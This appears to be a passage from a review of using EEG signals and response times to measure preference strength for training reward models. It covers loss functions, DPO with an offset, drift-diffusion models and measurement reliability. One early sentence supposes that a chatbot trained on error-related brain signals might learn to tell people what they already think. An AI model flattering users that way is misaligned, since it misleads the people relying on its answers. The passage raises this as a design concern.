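Text is harder still, because a reader may realise that an argument fails only several sentences after the faulty step, or the next day, whereas a wrong move in a maze happens at a definite moment. The problem may also be an omission, which doesn't happen at any particular time. Even in the maze, Xu and colleagues' decoder recognised wrong moves more often (77 per cent) than failures to move (72 per cent). Zhang and colleagues' satisfaction decoder doesn't need a moment of error because it estimates satisfaction with the whole output, but it has to learn the direction from each viewer's answers.

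A reader also has to notice an error to produce an ErrP. A plausible false statement would therefore not be penalized, while a true statement that contradicts the reader's beliefs could be. A chatbot trained on this signal might learn to tell people what they already think. Ordinary ratings have the same weakness, but a person can look something up before giving a rating, whereas an ErrP occurs within a second.

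## Using the late positive potential only for strength of preference

The proposals so far are attempts to infer direction from brain activity or from the situation, but a person can give it with one keypress. The LPP might then indicate how strongly they feel, which is what it seems to measure best. If someone picks image A over image B, a misleading LPP can't reverse that choice, and at worst makes a slight preference count as a strong one.

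None of the reward-modelling experiments described so far uses the LPP only for strength of preference, so we have to judge the idea from related evidence. The closest proposal is the intensity formula of Li, Meng and colleagues, which includes the LPP but also takes the direction of preference from the EEG.

Data on the strength of preferences can help a reward model predict choices that are not in its training data. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B. If A scores 3 points above C and 1 point above B, then B must score 2 points above C, even though nobody has compared B with C. Strength also matters when an outcome is uncertain, because a strong preference for a good result over a mediocre one might justify a small risk of disaster that a slight preference may not. Choices alone are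 a poor guide to strength when each pair is compared only once, as is usually the case.

### Weights, margins and offsets

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss treats every choice alike. A developer can add strength to it with a weight w or a margin m:

weighted loss = −w log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

margin loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Suppose the model already scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, and the developer sets w or m to 3 because the person felt strongly. The last column shows how hard the next training step pushes the two scores apart.

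| Loss | Value | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Weight of 3 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Margin of 3 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

A weight changes how much a pair counts when the model can't fit every pair at once. If people choose A over B 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is about 1.4 points, whatever weight those choices share. Adding a margin of 1 to each choice widens the gap to about 2.2. For a measure as noisy as the LPP, a weight is probably safer, because a margin carries measurement errors directly into the scores.

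*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applies a margin to DPO. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − Δ)

where s is the log-ratio score that DPO uses in place of a reward. The offset Δ depends on how much better the chosen output is:

Δ = α × f(quality of chosen − quality of rejected)

Here f is an increasing function and α sets how much the offset matters. With α = 0, this is ordinary DPO.

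In most of their experiments, Amini and colleagues set α to 1 and used the logarithm for f. A logarithm is negative for differences below 1. In their experiment with film reviews, quality ran from 0 to 2, so the offset could not exceed log 2, or 0.69, but a pair that differed by only 0.1 had an offset of −2.3. The offset therefore reduced the required gap for near-ties more than it increased the gap for strong preferences. This would suit the LPP poorly, since a noisy measure is worst at recognising near-ties.

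The offset helped most when there were few pairs. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ordinary DPO barely reduced the toxicity of a model's output, while DPO with an offset cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, the two were closer. But in the toxicity and film review experiments, a classifier supplied the quality scores and also graded the results, so the training used a nearly perfect measure of strength.

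A third experiment used people's ratings of summaries on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared summaries from the two trained models on 100 test prompts at each of five levels of randomness in the models' output. The model trained with an offset won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of the comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62 is clearly above half. The gain was modest even though people gave these ratings deliberately.

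### What response times have added to choices

Researchers have already tried combining people's choices with the time they take to choose. People usually choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they like the options about equally. Like the late positive potential, this time can indicate how strong a preference is but not which option the person prefers.

The standard account of this is the drift-diffusion model. Evidence builds up over time, drifting towards the better option at a rate equal to the difference in reward, r, with random fluctuations on top. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a (for one option) or −a (for the other). The model gives

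P(better option chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

average decision time = (a / r) × tanh(ar)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a scaling factor. The table shows both predictions for a = 1, with time in arbitrary units.

| Difference in reward | Better option chosen | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

A person almost always picks the better option whether the difference is 2 or 4, so telling the two apart would take hundreds of choices if choices were the only data. Decision time, however, is half as long when the difference is 4 as when it is 2.

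*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this relationship to find a person's favourite option with as few questions as possible. It estimates r/a by dividing the average choice (counted as +1 or −1) by the average decision time. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices and response times, adding the times reduced errors in identifying the best option. The times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. The researchers simulated the answers from a drift-diffusion model fitted to each participant, so the simulated people behaved exactly as the method assumes.

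Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the idea to neural networks with a loss that keeps small errors in the estimated decision times from having much effect on the learned reward. For linear rewards, they show that the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times avoids this. Training with their loss also worked better than training on choices alone on a large collection of generated images, but the choices and times were again simulated. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers models that adapt to a new kind of person from a few examples, without retraining. It finds that, under the drift-diffusion model, this is sometimes impossible from choices alone but becomes possible when response times are added.

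Kaufmann and colleagues developed a method that needs much weaker assumptions, because the signal only has to rise with strength of preference within one person's answers. It groups comparisons by annotator, sorts each group by the signal, and trains the reward model so that the gaps between its scores follow the same order. With simulated response times, the method matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry method using 61 to 83 per cent of the data, but real response times have done worse.

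They then applied it to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, with four people judging each pair. The table shows the change in score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, compared with using choices alone.

| Strength signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Annotator's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher (p = 0.41) |
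| Response time | No useful gain |

The recorded times may have been poor because annotators also had to fill in other fields, such as reasons for their choice. An LPP would have the advantage of coming from a fixed period after an image appears, before any form-filling. It would still need to be tested on real recordings, because a simulation that assumes the LPP rises smoothly with strength would almost certainly show a benefit, as the simulations of response time did.

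Kaufmann and colleagues also found that sorting the comparisons at random improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test set, apparently because the extra task kept the model from overfitting. The gain did not carry over to RewardBench 2. A test of the LPP should therefore compare real LPPs with shuffled ones, since any improvement over using choices alone could come from the extra task rather than the LPPs.

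### When the gap could be two or four

Response time depends on the difference between two options, which is what a margin should represent. The LPP instead gives a separate magnitude for each item, which leaves the difference uncertain.

In the earlier example, picture A was 3 points from neutral and picture B was 1 point from neutral. There are four possibilities:

| Valence of A | Valence of B | Viewer chooses | Gap |
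|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | A | 2 |
| +3 | −1 | A | 4 |
| −3 | +1 | B | 4 |
| −3 | −1 | B | 2 |

We can infer the sign of A from the choice, but not the sign of B. In general, the two possible gaps differ by twice the smaller magnitude, so the uncertainty is small when one picture is nearly neutral and large when both produce strong reactions. For example, two pictures that are each 3 points from neutral could be equally good or 6 points apart.

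Knowing how often the viewer likes pictures would help. If they like 90 per cent of them, and liking one picture doesn't make them more likely to like the other, the expected gap after they choose A is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4, or 2.2. This is close to the true gap for most pairs, but it is too small for pairs in which one picture is unpleasant, which a developer would most want to weight heavily.

Adding the two LPPs and using the total as a weight would not solve the problem either. A pair of pictures at +4 and +3.5 would get a very large weight, although the viewer hardly cares which one they get.

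A simple fix is to ask the viewer whether they like or dislike each picture. If they like both, the gap is 2, and if they like A but dislike B, it is 4. These answers also make some of the choices unnecessary, since anyone who likes A and dislikes B presumably prefers A. When the viewer likes both, the magnitudes predict that they will choose A. If they choose B, at least one of the LPP readings must be wrong. A developer could count how often this happens as an easy check on whether the LPP measures strength at all.

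The answers would also help correct for any difference in how strongly the LPP responds to good and bad things. For example, *Event-related brain responses to emotional words, pictures, and faces* reports a larger late response to negative pictures than to positive ones, and a larger response to positive pictures than to neutral ones. Because the answers would show which pictures a person liked, a designer could convert amplitude to strength separately for liked and disliked pictures.

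No conversion can help if the LPP measures something other than strength of feeling. In *Temporal Stability of Neural Markers of Motivated and Voluntary Attention*, Schupp, Flösch and colleagues (2025) showed 17 people explicit erotic pictures and pictures of couples hugging or kissing. The participants rated the erotic pictures 5.85 for pleasantness and the other couples 6.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The erotic pictures produced the larger LPP, even though their average rating was, if anything, slightly closer to neutral. Some participants may have loved the erotic pictures and others hated them, which would average out to a mild rating. If that isn't the explanation, a margin based on the LPP would overstate how much people cared about the erotic pictures.

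### One showing of one picture

Revers and colleagues measured each person's LPP for whole categories of pictures, but a reward model needs a value for each picture.

The experiment in which Schupp and colleagues showed the same three pictures 800 times each is the best guide to how noisy a single value would be. They modelled the individual responses using the type of picture, the number of showings so far and the viewer's identity. The model comparing the erotic and neutral pictures explained 5 per cent of the variation in the LPP, and the one comparing the mutilation and neutral pictures explained 3 per cent. Nearly all of this came from stable differences between viewers. Whether someone was looking at a mutilated body or an ordinary person therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation or less.

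The reported fit of these models implies that the noise in a single response had a standard deviation of about 3.4 microvolts in the erotic comparison and 4.2 in the mutilation comparison. Both are lower than the illustrative 10 microvolts used earlier, partly because each amplitude is an average over dozens of electrodes. But both are still more than five times the difference in response between the pictures.

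Suppose, more generously, that the true LPPs to a set of pictures have a standard deviation of 1 microvolt, which is roughly one point of salience on the line that Revers and colleagues fitted. The reliability of a picture's average LPP, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between pictures, is then

reliability = N / (N + 3.4²)

where N is the number of showings.

| Showings of each picture | Reliability |
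|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 27 | 0.70 |
| 43 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.90 |

With a reliability of 0.08, the best estimate of a picture's true LPP is only 8 per cent of the way from the average to the reading. If the reading is 5 microvolts above average, the best estimate is 0.4 microvolts above average. A developer who corrected the readings this way would give almost every pair the same margin. Without the correction, the differences between margins would be mostly noise.

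Published reliability figures look much better than this. The review *Stability, change, and reliable individual differences in electroencephalography measures* reports an average internal consistency of 0.85 for ERP amplitudes in adults. That figure measures how consistently an average over many trials distinguishes one person from another. It could be high even if every picture produced the same response in a given person, as long as some people had larger responses than others, so it doesn't measure how well a single response distinguishes one picture from another.

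Pooling responses to similar pictures could reduce the noise. Zhuang and colleagues did something similar for driving when they trained a network to predict the P3 from what the driver could see. A developer could train a network to predict the LPP from the image, then use its predictions to set the weights. Much of the noise would average out, but so would anything specific to one viewer's reaction to one image. The network might end up learning that pictures of people matter more than pictures of mugs, which the developer could find out without EEG.

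### Repeating the picture

Another way is to show the same picture many times. The LPP's overall amplitude fell slightly over the 800 showings (from 0.57 to 0.26 microvolts in the erotic comparison), but it still separated emotional from neutral pictures.

The showings would have to be mixed with other pictures, though. When the mutilation picture followed itself, its LPP averaged 1.06 microvolts, compared with 1.54 when it followed the neutral picture. When Schupp and colleagues used only trials that came straight after the mutilation picture, the LPP was reliably larger for the mutilation picture than for the neutral one in just 4 of the 16 students.

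Repetition is also hard to combine with reward training. At that experiment's rate of one picture a second, 27 showings would take nearly half a minute per picture. People might agree to this in a laboratory, but not while using an image generator, and they would not read a chatbot's answer 27 times.

### Differences between people and between days

Even with hundreds of showings, some people's LPPs barely respond to a picture that almost everyone finds upsetting. Only 10 of the 16 students had a reliably larger LPP for the mutilation picture than for the neutral one, although 15 did for the erotic picture. The standard deviation in average amplitude between students was also about 0.7 microvolts, more than the difference between the emotional and neutral pictures. If a designer pooled raw amplitudes, people with large LPPs would have more influence on the reward model, whether or not they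 felt more strongly. Ranking amplitudes within each person, as in the method for response times, would avoid this.

The ranking would work best if each person's LPP stayed stable over time. In the 2025 experiment, Schupp and colleagues tested 17 people twice, a week apart. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when people's scores relative to each other stay exactly the same and near 0 when they change at random. It was above 0.60 for the LPP, but the small sample made this estimate very uncertain. Results from the earlier studies they summarise vary widely. One found 0.84 for pleasant pictures and 0.82 for unpleasant ones across five sessions, while another found only 0.25 to 0.37 in combat veterans over 12 weeks.

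Those figures are for the amplitude itself. Differences between amplitudes, such as pleasant minus neutral, have often had only poor to fair reliability. This is a particular problem for margins, because subtracting one amplitude from another removes much of what is stable about the person and keeps the noise from both.

### Long answers have no single onset

Long answers add the problem of timing mentioned earlier, because no single moment marks when a response should begin.

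Researchers can give each word an onset by showing the words one at a time, or by using an eye tracker to record when the reader looks at each one. The responses then overlap. At 250 words a minute, a new word arrives every 240 ms. The part of the LPP from 400 to 1000 ms after one word therefore coincides with the reading of the next four words, and each of those produces its own response. The recorded voltage is roughly a sum:

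x(t) = s₁(t − t₁) + s₂(t − t₂) + … + noise

where sᵢ is the response to word i, and tᵢ is the moment the reader saw it. Regression can separate the overlapping responses if the timing between words varies enough and many words share the same kind of response. It can't reliably recover a separate response to every single word from one reading. Leaving a full second between words would reduce the overlap, but a 300-word answer would then take five minutes to read, and the reader couldn't look back at an earlier sentence.

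Cheap equipment can record some responses to language. *Exploring the Utility of the Muse Headset for Capturing the N400* tested a consumer headset on the N400, a negative ERP at around 400 ms that is larger when a word doesn't fit its context. The researchers needed 24 trials with related meanings and 27 with unrelated meanings to reach 0.70 on dependability, a measure of internal consistency. Seven participants had too few usable trials. Here too, the results are averages for a type of word, not values for particular words.

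Training requires a measure of how much better the reader found one answer than the other. Even a perfect measurement of the LPP for every word would not provide this, because careful and careless answers about cancer both contain many emotional words. A designer could instead show a short label for each answer after the person has read both, and record the response to the label. This would provide a clear onset, but the response might reflect the effort of remembering the answer or preparing to choose, since task relevance alone can enlarge the LPP.

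### The cost of a label

Revers and colleagues spent half an hour preparing each participant, or 12 seconds for each of the 150 pictures. The session itself took another 8 seconds per picture, which included two ratings by keypress, one for pleasantness and one for arousal. The picture and the pauses took a little over 4 seconds on average, which leaves less than 2 seconds for each rating.

So the participants could report how they felt about a picture in under 2 seconds, while the EEG preparation alone took 12 seconds per picture. Longer sessions would spread the preparation over more pictures, but it would take about 900 pictures to bring it down to 2 seconds each, and showing that many at the same pace would take over an hour even without ratings. Each picture would still have only one LPP reading, with a reliability of perhaps 0.08.

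The pleasantness rating also contains more information than the LPP. Ratings of 8 and 4 put one picture at +3 and the other at −1, which gives the direction, both magnitudes and the gap of 4. The researchers calculated salience from these same ratings, so their finding that the LPP follows salience can't show that the LPP measures strength better than the keypress does.

People's reports of strength contain errors too, as the small gain from "slight" and "clear" labels on MultiPref suggests. The LPP could be worth measuring if it added information that the reports lack. To find out, researchers would need a measure of strength that doesn't depend on ratings, such as how much money people will give up to get one item instead of another. They would then have to test whether the LPP and ratings together predict that measure better than ratings alone. For now, a developer with money to spend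 on measuring strength would probably do better to pay several people to judge each pair. Agreement among four annotators gave the largest gain on MultiPref, and the extra judgments also make it more certain which item people prefer.

Recording the LPP may be more worthwhile for someone who already wears an EEG cap to communicate, because it needs no extra preparation and each deliberate answer may take them a great deal of effort. If they can indicate which of two images they prefer, the LPP recorded as each image appeared could roughly indicate how strong the preference is, without another question. The method would need to work from very few showings, and for a person whose LPP might hardly respond.
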